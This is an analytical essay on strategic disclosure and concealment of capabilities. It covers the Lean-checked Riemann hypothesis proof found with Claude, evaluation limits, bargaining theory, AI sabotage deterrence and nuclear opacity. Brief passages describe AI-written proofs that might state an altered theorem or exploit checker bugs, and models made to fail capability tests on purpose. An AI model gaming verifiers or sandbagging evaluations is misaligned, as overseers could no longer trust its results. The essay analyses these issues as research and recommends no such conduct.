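"Checked in Lean" can still mean less than it seems to. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard lists four questions to ask about AI-written code: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code runs without errors, whether it proves that statement and not an altered one, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. He wrote it after OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes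 his finding that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic had begun trading on the stock market a day earlier. Alpöge rejected the cynical explanation of the timing. A motive to impress investors would justify discounting a press release, but it can't make an invalid proof pass formal verification.

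The proof passed all four of Buzzard's tests within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal statement came from Lean's existing mathematical library, where experts had already examined it. Dozens of people ran the code successfully, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Lean's kernel and several checkers written by other people accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein repeated the main checks on his university's computers and published his scripts so others could too.

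Someone faking a proof would most obviously target the programs that check it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. He responded by building a checker with its own formal proof of correctness, and it was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof. Anyone with a false proof would have had to get it past all of these checkers at once, so a weaker developer could not have faked the result.

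Anthropic could, in principle, have falsely credited Claude, because a valid proof doesn't record who had the ideas. Software must have written most of the code, since a person would have to write about 4,600 lines a day for ten years to produce 17 million. The origin of the mathematics is harder to establish. Alpöge, an expert in the field who guided the work, credits Claude with the decisive idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Maier adds that Alpöge admits he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, which makes it less likely that he supplied them. But all of these statements come from Alpöge, who works for the company whose model he is praising.

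Accounts of the effort also differ. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, but *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that describes months of expert-guided work with Claude. The report contrasts this work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. If both descriptions are right, OpenAI's results are better evidence of what a model can do alone, even though the Riemann hypothesis is a far harder problem.

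Three months earlier, Anthropic had been more open about the human role in a lesser result. It had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude produced a partial result about the same mathematical function. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and directed 60 copies of itself, while its human supervisors offered little more than encouragement. Anthropic said two of its mathematicians, including Alpöge, then examined the work and another employee helped produce the Lean version. This account of who did what is useful, but it too relies on the company's own statements.

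The proof also doesn't show how much computing it took, and the blog Grey Enlightenment points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's infrastructure he used. A model that finds such a proof for $10,000 is a much more powerful tool than one that needs $100 million. Outsiders also don't know how many other famous problems Anthropic tried without success. People had named the Riemann hypothesis for decades as the problem to watch, so this matters less than it would for an obscure conjecture. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes this point against the suspicion that AI only solves famous problems that happen to suit it.

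These gaps matter more to some audiences than to others. A rival government wants to know what Anthropic's staff, models and chips can achieve together, and the proof shows this for one very hard problem. A customer who will use Claude without a number theorist needs to know what the model can do alone.

Neither audience can assume that the ability shown by the proof extends to other fields. Spence noted that the cost of a signal may fall with one kind of ability and not with another. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be reliably tested, including improvements to AI itself. This is plausible because a computer can give a model clear feedback on such tasks, but the proof does not test the prediction. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving the problem, will not pay until mathematicians understand the proof, according to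 AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). That condition concerns human understanding, so the refusal to pay is no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

### Proving strength and proving weakness

A demonstration shows the minimum a developer can do. After November 2026 nobody could reasonably deny that Anthropic, with its experts and chips, could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the company might be able to do much more. No comparable demonstration can establish a maximum, because a model may fail a test when it lacks the ability, when the testers used a poor scaffold, or when its developer wanted it to fail.

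Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a developer's model can break into a certain kind of computer network. If the model does so in front of witnesses, the estimate rises to 100 percent. If the model fails and nobody had a reason to hold it back, the estimate falls close to zero. But if half of the developers with a capable model would make it fail on purpose, the estimate falls only to 25 percent. If all of them would, the rival learns nothing from the failure and the estimate stays at 40 percent.

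*Demonstrating Restraint* describes the same difficulty at the scale of a country. To believe that the United States lacked a dangerous capability, a rival would have to verify that the American systems it knew about lacked it and that there were no others. The second task might mean tracking large amounts of compute across the country to rule out secret data centres. Even a thorough examination of a known model can become outdated, because anyone with the weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

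A developer accused of exaggerating can answer with a successful test if it has the capability, but no test can show that it isn't hiding something. Even if it opens its records and computers to inspectors, they must still consider what they were not shown.

### What a demonstration gives away

A demonstration, like a published test score, can help the actor's rivals, and how much it helps depends on what the actor shows. Releasing weights gives rivals the model itself. Selling access lets them study the model's answers and train their own models to imitate them. The Riemann proof revealed less, since Alpöge published only the proof and not the model that helped find it. Others still learned from it quickly. Within two days, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the proof, produced with help from Claude and two competing AI systems, and a shortened version of the proof appeared on 25 November.

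Any successful demonstration also reveals that the feat is possible. Yudkowsky says that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. A competitor that had planned around that date now knew that the forecast was nine years too late, and that a large investment in similar methods might pay off. The competitor would have learned this even if Anthropic had shown the proof only to a few trusted mathematicians and let them announce the result.

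Developers can limit the damage by choosing who sees the evidence. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without passing on all the evidence for it. Listeners would then have to trust the auditors, and a foreign government might not trust any auditor that the developer's own government would accept.

A demonstration can sometimes lose an actor more than it gains. If the one in the example at the start also gave competitors a secret worth 9, the strong developer would lose 12 in all and gain only 10. The developer, or an armed force that relies on surprise, might instead choose a more modest demonstration that gives away only 2, if being believed at that level is worth more than the total loss of 5. Listeners would then have sound evidence of a minimum capability, well below what the actor can really do.

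## Looking strong to deter, looking weak to avoid limits or attack

An armed force that hides its best weapons to keep the advantage of surprise cannot use them to deter rivals in peacetime. Governments face this choice between surprise and deterrence whenever they bargain with a state they might later have to fight.

### Why rational states mislead each other

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both would be better off settling beforehand. Suppose two states could divide $100 peacefully or fight for all of it, with war costing each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If both are certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can give both that much. With these costs, a deal becomes impossible once their estimates of their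 own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent.

The states could settle such a disagreement by telling each other what they know about their forces, but each wants the best deal it can get. A state may exaggerate its strength or resolve to win concessions or discourage later challenges. It may hide its strength if revealing it would expose its forces to attack or spoil a first strike. It may also hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

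Both kinds of misrepresentation contributed to the July 1914 crisis. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to talk this way whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier the German official Jagow had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how firmly Germany supported Austria's plans. Fearon thinks this may be why Britain did not see that it needed to give a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become harder.

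The 1904 war between Japan and Russia is his example of hidden strength. Russian leaders were almost sure they could win and refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how much its own army had improved. It could not simply announce its strength, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

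### How a strong state can gain by looking weak

Fearon noted that nobody had yet worked out the theory of concealed strength. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) worked it out for a dispute between two states. Only State 1 knows whether it is weak or strong. It begins by demanding a share of the prize. If State 2 accepts, the dispute ends. If State 2 rejects the demand, war follows, and it must decide whether to pay for extra arms before fighting. State 2 makes these choices after hearing the demand, so the demand affects both whether it fights and how well it prepares.

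The following numbers are invented, but they satisfy Slantchev's conditions. The prize is worth 100, war costs each side 5, and extra arms cost State 2 another 10.

| State 1 | Its chance of winning if State 2 does not arm | Its chance of winning if State 2 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 24% |
| Strong | 80% | 54% |

State 2 gains 26 from arming if State 1 is strong, but only 6, less than the cost of arming, if State 1 is weak. So State 2 arms only if it thinks State 1 is more than 20 percent likely to be strong. A strong State 1 would like to look strong while it bargains and weak if war breaks out, but it can't do both because it can make only one demand.

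Suppose State 2 initially thinks that State 1 is equally likely to be weak or strong. In one equilibrium, a weak State 1 always demands 45. A strong State 1 demands 69 three times out of four and 45 otherwise. State 2 rejects 75 percent of demands for 69, and arms when it does. It rejects 30 percent of demands for 45, and does not arm.

A strong State 1 averages 54 whether it demands 69 or 45. If it demands 69, it gets 69 a quarter of the time and otherwise fights a prepared opponent, which is worth 49 to it. If it demands 45, it gets 45 seven times out of ten and otherwise fights an unprepared opponent, which is worth 75. The advantage of fighting an unprepared opponent offsets the smaller settlement. A weak State 1 has no reason to copy the larger demand, because it would average 31.5 instead of 39.

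In the usual models of crises, a state that asks for little reveals that it is weak. Here, a modest demand only lowers State 2's estimate of the chance that its opponent is strong from 50 percent to 20 percent, because one modest demand in five comes from a strong state. With these numbers, that strong state would prefer State 2 to reject the demand and fight unprepared.

Slantchev finds, counterintuitively, that strong states feign weakness less often when surprise is more valuable. If a strong State 1's chance of defeating an unprepared opponent rises from 80 to 90 percent, State 2 has more to lose by being caught unprepared, so it arms on a slighter suspicion. The strong state then feigns weakness about 15 percent of the time instead of 25. A reputation for strength also makes feigning less common. With the original numbers, if State 2 is already 80 percent sure that its opponent is strong,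 the strong state feigns weakness only about 6 percent of the time.

The same game has other equilibria, including some in which the demand fully reveals State 1's strength and some in which weak states bluff. Slantchev gives reasons for preferring the equilibria with feints, but we cannot use the model to estimate how often real governments feint.

### China's entry into Korea

Slantchev's main case is the Korean War. In late September 1950 American leaders had to decide whether to continue north across the 38th parallel and unify Korea by force. They judged the risk of Chinese intervention negligible, largely because China had not made the preparations they expected, such as sending significant numbers of troops across the Yalu River, readying Beijing for air raids or mobilising its economy. China's demands were also fairly mild. At one point it indicated that South Korean troops could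 cross the parallel as long as American troops did not.

In late November the American command in the Far East estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. On 24 November General MacArthur began an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, and their counter-attack defeated the offensive. The soldiers had come by mountain roads and hidden themselves and their equipment during the day. Any unit that had to march in daylight stood still when aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot a man who moved.

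An open show of force might have kept American troops away from China's border. Slantchev argues that China hid its army because American aircraft could have destroyed an exposed force before it fought, and because Washington might have committed more troops if it had known what it was facing. China gave up some chance of deterring the offensive in order to do better if deterrence failed.

Some historians think that China wanted to fight all along, and others that its warnings were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them. Slantchev rejects both views, but he built his model with Korea in mind, so the case illustrates his theory more than it tests it. On any of these readings, American analysts were wrong to treat the lack of visible preparations as evidence that there were few troops, because a large army hiding from aircraft would have looked much the same.

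### When revealing a secret weapon pays

China had to choose during a war. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that states that expect to compete for decades without fighting have more reason to reveal their capabilities. The paper studies "clandestine capabilities", which depend on the adversary not knowing about them. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working as soon as the enemy finds the flaw. A state gets no political benefit from such a method while keeping it secret, but may lose the method by revealing it.

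Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability more readily when it has or could develop another way of achieving the same thing, and when the adversary seems unlikely to respond with effective countermeasures.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), an earlier article by Green and Long, illustrates both conditions with Cold War cases. The United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s but kept this secret because it feared the Soviet Union would make them quieter. When a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviet Union responded, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. East German intelligence sources describe CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command systems. If the sources are right, the programme was a clear case for secrecy, since the Soviet Union could probably have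 fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States made the opposite choice and released intercepted radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept such messages was useful but not unique. To prevent further interception, the Soviet air defence forces would also have had to replace their procedures and encryption at great expense, which Green and Long think they were likely to resist.

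*Conceal or Reveal?* tests the two conditions on the longer history of American antisubmarine warfare and finds that they predict what the United States revealed and what it hid. This is better evidence than a few short examples, but it covers only one country and one kind of weapon.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state can often show what a weapon does while hiding how it does it. Green and Long had described something similar in 2017. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked, while allegedly feeding it misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft, though a secret system might have left no evidence. Holmes adds that forces may use a very secret weapon badly because they never practise with it.

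Revealing a technology also risks spreading it, as Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Correspondence*, an exchange that began as a reply to Green and Long. An adversary that cannot counter a weapon may still be able to copy it, and so may countries outside the original rivalry. A state that considers only the risk of countermeasures would then reveal too much.

States that reveal secret capabilities aren't always confident. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies three situations in which states reveal them during a crisis. They may do it as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

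### A state with advanced AI

Some AI capabilities lose more value than others when revealed. If a government reveals which flaws its model found in a rival's military networks, it loses some of its advantage because the rival can repair them. By Green and Long's reasoning, the government should hide the model unless it has other ways into the networks. A rival can't disable a model's general ability at mathematics or programming by learning about it, though the rival may work harder to match it. A government can also follow Holmes's advice and publish a model's results without its weights or training methods.

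Several motives push a government towards overstating its AI capabilities:

- **Deterrence.** A rival that expects to lose a confrontation is less likely to start one.
- **Allies.** Holmes observes that countries side with likely winners, so a government that seems to be ahead can hold its alliances together and attract new partners.
- **Talent.** Researchers who want to work at the frontier may move to whichever country seems to have reached it.
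- **Bargaining.** Before anybody has agreed on limits, a state that seems close to a breakthrough can ask for more in return for stopping.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump insisting that the United States is leading China "and all others". This claim would serve all four purposes, so he would have had reason to make it whether or not it was true.

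Other motives push towards understatement:

- **Fear of attack.** A rival that believes it is about to fall permanently behind may sabotage data centres or start a war while it still can.
- **Export controls.** Foreign officials have more reason to restrict chips if they think the chips are producing results.
- **Limits based on current capability.** If negotiators will set a ceiling for everyone by looking at the leader, the leader may want to look less advanced.
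- **Complacency.** A rival that thinks it is comfortably ahead may spend less and defend itself less carefully.

The fear of attack depends on how much AI could change the military balance. Rendall and colleagues report concerns that AI might find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. They also cite Fearon's later argument that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligent system. If governments believe him, they have less reason to attack a leader in AI, and the leader has less reason to hide its capabilities. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears could make states quick to strike in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could both go to war expecting to win.

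### Before, during and after negotiations

Before talks begin, a government usually has a bargaining motive to overstate its AI capabilities. If it wants concessions in return for restraint, it has to seem able to keep advancing without a deal. The exception is a government so far ahead that its rival might attack instead of negotiating. That government gains by looking strong enough to make a deal worthwhile, but not so strong that its rival thinks a deal would come too late.

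Once talks begin, whether a state overstates or understates its capability depends on the rule under discussion. In the table, a state's true capability is 80 on an invented scale, its rival's is 60, and neither can check the other's declaration.

| Proposed rule | Profitable declaration | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| Each side stops at its own declared level | 100 | Room to grow by 20 |
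| Each side cuts its declared level by 20 percent | 100 | It "cuts" to 80, where it already is |
| Both sides stop at the leader's declared level | 65 | The rival must stop at 65 while the state secretly keeps 80 |
| Extra duties apply above a threshold of 70 | 65 | It escapes the duties |

An analyst who knows only that a state is negotiating therefore can't tell whether it is overstating or understating its capabilities. A government may even change its claims when the draft changes. Slantchev's model also applies to what governments ask for. A state that readily accepts a low ceiling may have little to lose, or it may have a strong hidden programme and expect the talks to fail.

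After a treaty takes effect, a state has reason to understate anything the treaty limits. But it may also want its rival to believe it could restart quickly, because that would discourage the rival from cheating. It can pursue both aims by saying its systems comply while drawing attention to its idle chips and experienced researchers. A government planning to leave the treaty has less reason to give such hints, since it gains more from surprise.

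### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states could restrain each other without a treaty. They were concerned that superintelligence, which they define as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, could give one country lasting dominance. Under their scheme, any state that tries to build it alone can expect its rivals to disable the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could respond to a nuclear attack by destroying the other.

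A state that relies on nuclear retaliation wants its rival to know that it can retaliate. Under the sabotage scheme, each state wants its AI project to look less advanced than it is, because its rival has to discover the project before it is finished. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this criticism and suggests that China, for example, might spread false information to seem further behind.

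Suppose a state would gain 100 from finishing superintelligence in secret and lose 50 if a rival discovered and wrecked the project. If the chance of discovery is 80 percent, the state would lose 20 on average, so it stays out. If better secrecy lowers that chance to 60 percent, the state would gain 10 on average, so it goes ahead. Deterrence then fails even though the rival would still discover most such projects.

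AI Frontiers gives four reasons why a rival's AI progress would be difficult to detect. Chips, compute and data centres are imperfect guides to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to respond. Work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Finally, spies who can follow a rival's progress can also steal its methods, which raises tensions and gives the rival another reason for secrecy.

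Mistakes in the other direction are dangerous too. Suppose there are 100 large AI projects, 10 of them close to superintelligence, and warning signs appear in 80 percent of the dangerous projects and 20 percent of the harmless ones. A rival that attacks whenever it sees warning signs will hit 8 dangerous projects and 18 harmless ones, and miss 2 dangerous ones. If the dangerous projects hide well enough to halve their warning signs, the rival will miss 6 of them and still attack 18 harmless ones.

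Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated part of this problem. According to AI Frontiers, they think it is relatively easy to spy on and sabotage a rival's project, and they also want states to watch what the rival's scientists are doing. They want rivals to communicate, verify each other's activities and learn to tell threatening projects from data centres that only serve consumers. If development later needs fewer computers or spreads to more places, they expect AI to help with verification.

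This answer is fairly persuasive for a project that needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but weaker for advances in algorithms and for working out what a known data centre is doing. AI Frontiers also objects that AI verification tools did not yet exist and might arrive too late. Communication helps only if states have some reason to be truthful, and a state that expects to be sabotaged if it answers honestly has a strong reason to lie.

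The threat of sabotage is hard to make credible without weakening it. A state that has secretly gained access to a rival's data centres could prove it by switching something off, but the rival would then look for the weakness and fix it. Under Green and Long's two conditions, the state should reveal its access only if it has other ways in or expects the rival to be slow to respond. A missile strike does not depend on secrecy in this way, but a threat to launch one is less believable because the strike could start a war.

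Under the scheme, a state that really is behind would also have trouble proving it. It would like to say so and be left alone, but a state close to success would say the same thing, and inspectors could not rule out hidden data centres.

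## Deliberate ambiguity and nuclear opacity

Some weak states would rather not prove they are weak, because a rival's doubt protects them. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 4 by attacking an armed one. If the target is armed with probability p, the attacker's expected gain is (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p, so it holds back once p exceeds 20 percent. An unarmed state that others think is 30 percent likely to have weapons is therefore safe, and an inspection would endanger it by showing that it is unarmed.

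Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving others unsure whether one has a capability. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) traces the phrase "deterrence by doubt" to an Iraqi general, who used it to describe Saddam Hussein's policy.

Observers normally take silence as bad news. If every armed state showed its weapons to inspectors, observers would conclude that a silent state had none. Ambiguity therefore helps an unarmed state bluff only if some armed states also stay silent.

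### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) explains why an armed state might do so. In its model, a big power, A, faces a small power, B, that starts without advanced weapons. B can invest in developing them, but the attempt may fail, and A sees neither the attempt nor the result. B then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and A decides whether to attack.

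A's leader may be a dove who doesn't want to attack, a hawk who would attack even if B is armed, or an opportunist who attacks only if B seems weak enough. B's leader is usually normal but may be "crazy", meaning that he might, for example, share his weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot tell what kind of leader owns them. If B is armed and lets inspectors in, A may decide that B's leader is crazy and attack to remove the danger. This inference is reasonable because a crazy leader values the weapons more in peacetime and so gains more from avoiding an attack. A normal leader with weapons therefore refuses inspection, just as an unarmed leader does.

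The model also has an equilibrium in which B's capabilities always become known. The following numbers are invented but satisfy the paper's conditions. Six in ten possible leaders of A would never attack. The rest would gain between 0 and 4 by attacking an unarmed B, with every value equally likely, but attacking lowers A's payoff by a further 21 if B is armed. If A leaves an armed B alone, A loses 5 if B's leader is normal and 31 if he is crazy. Five percent of B's possible leaders are crazy. B loses 2 by trying to arm and succeeds half the time. If A attacks, B loses 30 if it is unarmed and 10 if it is armed.

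| Outcome | B's capabilities always revealed | B's capabilities never revealed |
|---|---|---|
| A normal B tries to arm | 100% | 30% |
| B ends up armed | 50% | 17% |
| A attacks | 20% | 20% |
| A attacks and finds B armed | 0% | 3% |
| Average loss to a normal B | 8 | 6 |

If A will learn whether B is armed, weapons protect B from a 40 percent chance of attack, so every B tries to get them. If A can't learn this, it attacks 20 percent of the time whether or not B has weapons. Weapons then help B only after an attack has begun, and trying to get them is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2, which equals the cost of trying. Some normal leaders try and others don't, perhaps because their costs differ slightly, and this mix keeps A unsure.

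In this example, ambiguity leaves every type of A better off as well, because B arms less often. But A sometimes attacks an armed B that it would have left alone had it known B was armed. With other numbers, such mistakes can make ambiguity worse for B than full disclosure. Ambiguity also does not benefit A when weapons are so expensive that B would not pursue them even under inspection. If weapons are so cheap that B arms anyway, an opportunistic A would prefer to see the inspectors' report.

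In that last case, free messages can help. A can send B either a conciliatory message or a tough one that amounts to a demand for inspections. Opportunists in the middle of the range send the tough message because they would act on what the inspectors found. B responds by trying to arm, and it admits the inspectors if it succeeds. Doves and hawks already know what they will do, so they send the conciliatory message to discourage B from arming. B can't tell doves from hawks, so the conciliatory message reassures B only if hawks are rare compared with doves.

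### When doubt invites attack

Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist wants to attack a state that has no weapons, but other attackers want to destroy the weapons. If such an attacker gains 4 by destroying a weapon and loses 1 by attacking when there is none, it will attack whenever it thinks the chance of a weapon is above 20 percent. It would therefore attack on the same suspicion that would deter the attacker in the opening example.

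*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) studies such an attacker, which relies on imperfect intelligence and doesn't know how much the other state would lose by opening its facilities. Some leaders would rather be attacked than lose face by admitting inspectors. This can lead to what the paper calls a tragic outcome, in which a state builds no bomb, the attacker's intelligence correctly reports this, and the attacker strikes anyway.

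For example, suppose the attacker thinks a state refusing inspection is 60 percent likely to have a bomb, and the attacker's intelligence is right 80 percent of the time. A report of no bomb lowers the estimate only to 27 percent, which is still high enough to justify an attack. If the intelligence were right 95 percent of the time, the estimate would fall to 7 percent. Jelnov and colleagues likewise find that better intelligence makes the attacker more cautious. Worse intelligence never makes the other state less likely to build a bomb and often makes it more likely. Ambiguity has the opposite effect in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

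Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, also consider ambiguity dangerous. If states can see each other's military investments, the threat of preventive war deters those investments, and peace holds. If they can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rivals with a finished weapon. Knowing this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

Benson and Wen accept that doubt about whether a state is armed can deter an attack, but they think this is rare. Suppose one state in four badly wants weapons, and a stronger power would lose 7 by leaving such a state armed. It would lose 5 by attacking an armed state and 1 by attacking an unarmed one. If only the motivated states arm and nobody can identify them, the stronger power loses 2 on average by attacking and 1.75 by waiting, so it waits. If it can see which states are armed, it knows they are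 the motivated ones and attacks them, because it would lose more by leaving them armed.

Ambiguity prevents an attack in this example, but Benson and Wen find that it is better for everyone only under restrictive conditions. For instance, the weaker state must expect the weapon's benefit in a war to outweigh the costs of both developing it and fighting. They suggest India before its 1998 nuclear test as a rare case. Over most of the range they examine, inspections are more likely than ambiguity to bring peace. In their model, the stronger power can also pay a state to disarm, and it may do so more readily when inspectors can confirm the result.

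Benson and Wen point out that 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which subjects members without nuclear weapons to inspection. This suggests that most governments see little benefit in ambiguity, although many may never have wanted a bomb. We also can't infer how many real states fall within a range in a model from the range's size. The disagreement between these models depends largely on whether the likely attacker wants to exploit weakness or remove a threat.

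### Israel's opacity

Opacity is a lasting policy of neither confirming nor denying a capability that others believe exists. Israel's nuclear policy is the best-known example, but it began with a lie. In early 1960, American diplomats in a helicopter noticed the Dimona nuclear facility under construction in the Negev desert, and their Israeli escort told them it was a textile factory. According to Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026), American inspectors never found Dimona's underground plant, which made plutonium for bombs. An Israeli documentary reports that officials walled off the plant's lift before each visit.

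From 1965 Israel repeatedly promised that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In their collection of declassified American documents, Burr and Cohen (2014) describe how the United States and Israel argued over that word in 1968 while negotiating the sale of Phantom jets. Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official, said that a country introduced nuclear weapons once it had all the physical parts of one. Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said that it did so only by testing a weapon or officially acknowledging it. The letters that completed the sale left each government free to use its own definition, so Israel could own a finished bomb and still keep its promise as Rabin defined it.

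The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) dates Israel's first nuclear device to 1967 or earlier. By 1969 senior American officials wanted to press Israel to stop, and some wanted to withhold jets as leverage. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, supported some of their ideas but thought secrecy might be enough. He wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". President Nixon decided against withholding the jets.

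Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone on 26 September 1969. Neither country's archives appear to hold a record of what they agreed. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test a weapon, declare it or let it become visible, and that the United States stopped applying pressure. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House then ended the annual American visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, some of whom were still trying to arrange another visit months later.

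Opacity gave Israel a deterrent that other governments did not have to respond to in public. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist quoted in Egypt Independent, argues that an announcement could pressure other countries in the region to build their own weapons. It might also trigger American sanctions or limits on arms sales. Silence also let the United States oppose the spread of nuclear weapons without publicly confronting its ally. These benefits do not require much doubt about whether Israel has the bomb, so its policy differs from the ambiguity in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where the possibility that a state has weapons can protect it even if it has none.

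The arsenal's deterrent effect is harder to establish. Joaquin Castro's office (2026) notes in a letter to the Secretary of State that Iranian missiles targeted the nuclear facilities at Dimona during the war that began in February 2026. Belief in an Israeli bomb did not prevent those strikes, though it may have prevented worse attacks.

Israel's policy depended on successive American governments staying silent too. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced. The policy also depended to some extent on the silence of adversaries. According to Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes*, Kissinger thought the Soviet Union might have reasons for not wanting to know. If Moscow had publicly confirmed the weapons, its Arab partners could have asked it for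 help in matching them.

Israel has kept this policy despite serious leaks. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs of weapon components. In 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert listed Israel alongside nuclear powers in a television interview. Neither disclosure led Israel to declare an arsenal, which public estimates put at about 90 warheads (Rostampour, *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). In June 2026 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that most of the world believes Israel has nuclear weapons, but that "as a feature of our foreign policy" the United States did not discuss them in that way (Jewish Insider, *Rubio defends Israeli operations in Lebanon, despite Trump-Netanyahu spat*, 2026).

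That silence is becoming harder to defend in Washington. Castro and other House Democrats wrote to Rubio in May that the United States was fighting beside Israel without telling Congress what might lead Israel to use nuclear weapons. The historian Avner Cohen, who co-edited the 1969 documents, has called opacity a "helpful fiction" that harms democracy at home. Arms Control Wonk's *Amimut* (2011) summarises his view that if Iran acquired nuclear weapons, Israel would have to declare its own to strengthen deterrence.

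### Iraq before 2003

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s and was working on biological and nuclear weapons when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, saying that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction, but they found no usable stockpiles.

The 2004 Duelfer report by the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Saddam wanted to end international sanctions and hoped to revive some weapons programmes later. He regarded Iran as his main enemy and believed that chemical weapons had stopped its offensives in the 1980s. According to the report, he tried to satisfy the inspectors enough to escape sanctions while leaving Iran unsure of his strength. But the investigators found no written plan for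 reviving the programmes, and they inferred much of his thinking from interviews with him and his captured officials.

Woods, Lacey and Williamson (2006), whom Baliga and Sjöström cite, offer more direct evidence. After Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he "flatly rejected a suggestion that the regime remove all doubts" because he thought removing them would encourage his enemies to attack. Jelnov and colleagues add that many in the ruling circle still believed in the weapons just before the war, so the truth could have weakened him at home. He also did not expect ground forces to reach the heart of Iraq, so defiance seemed less risky than it was.

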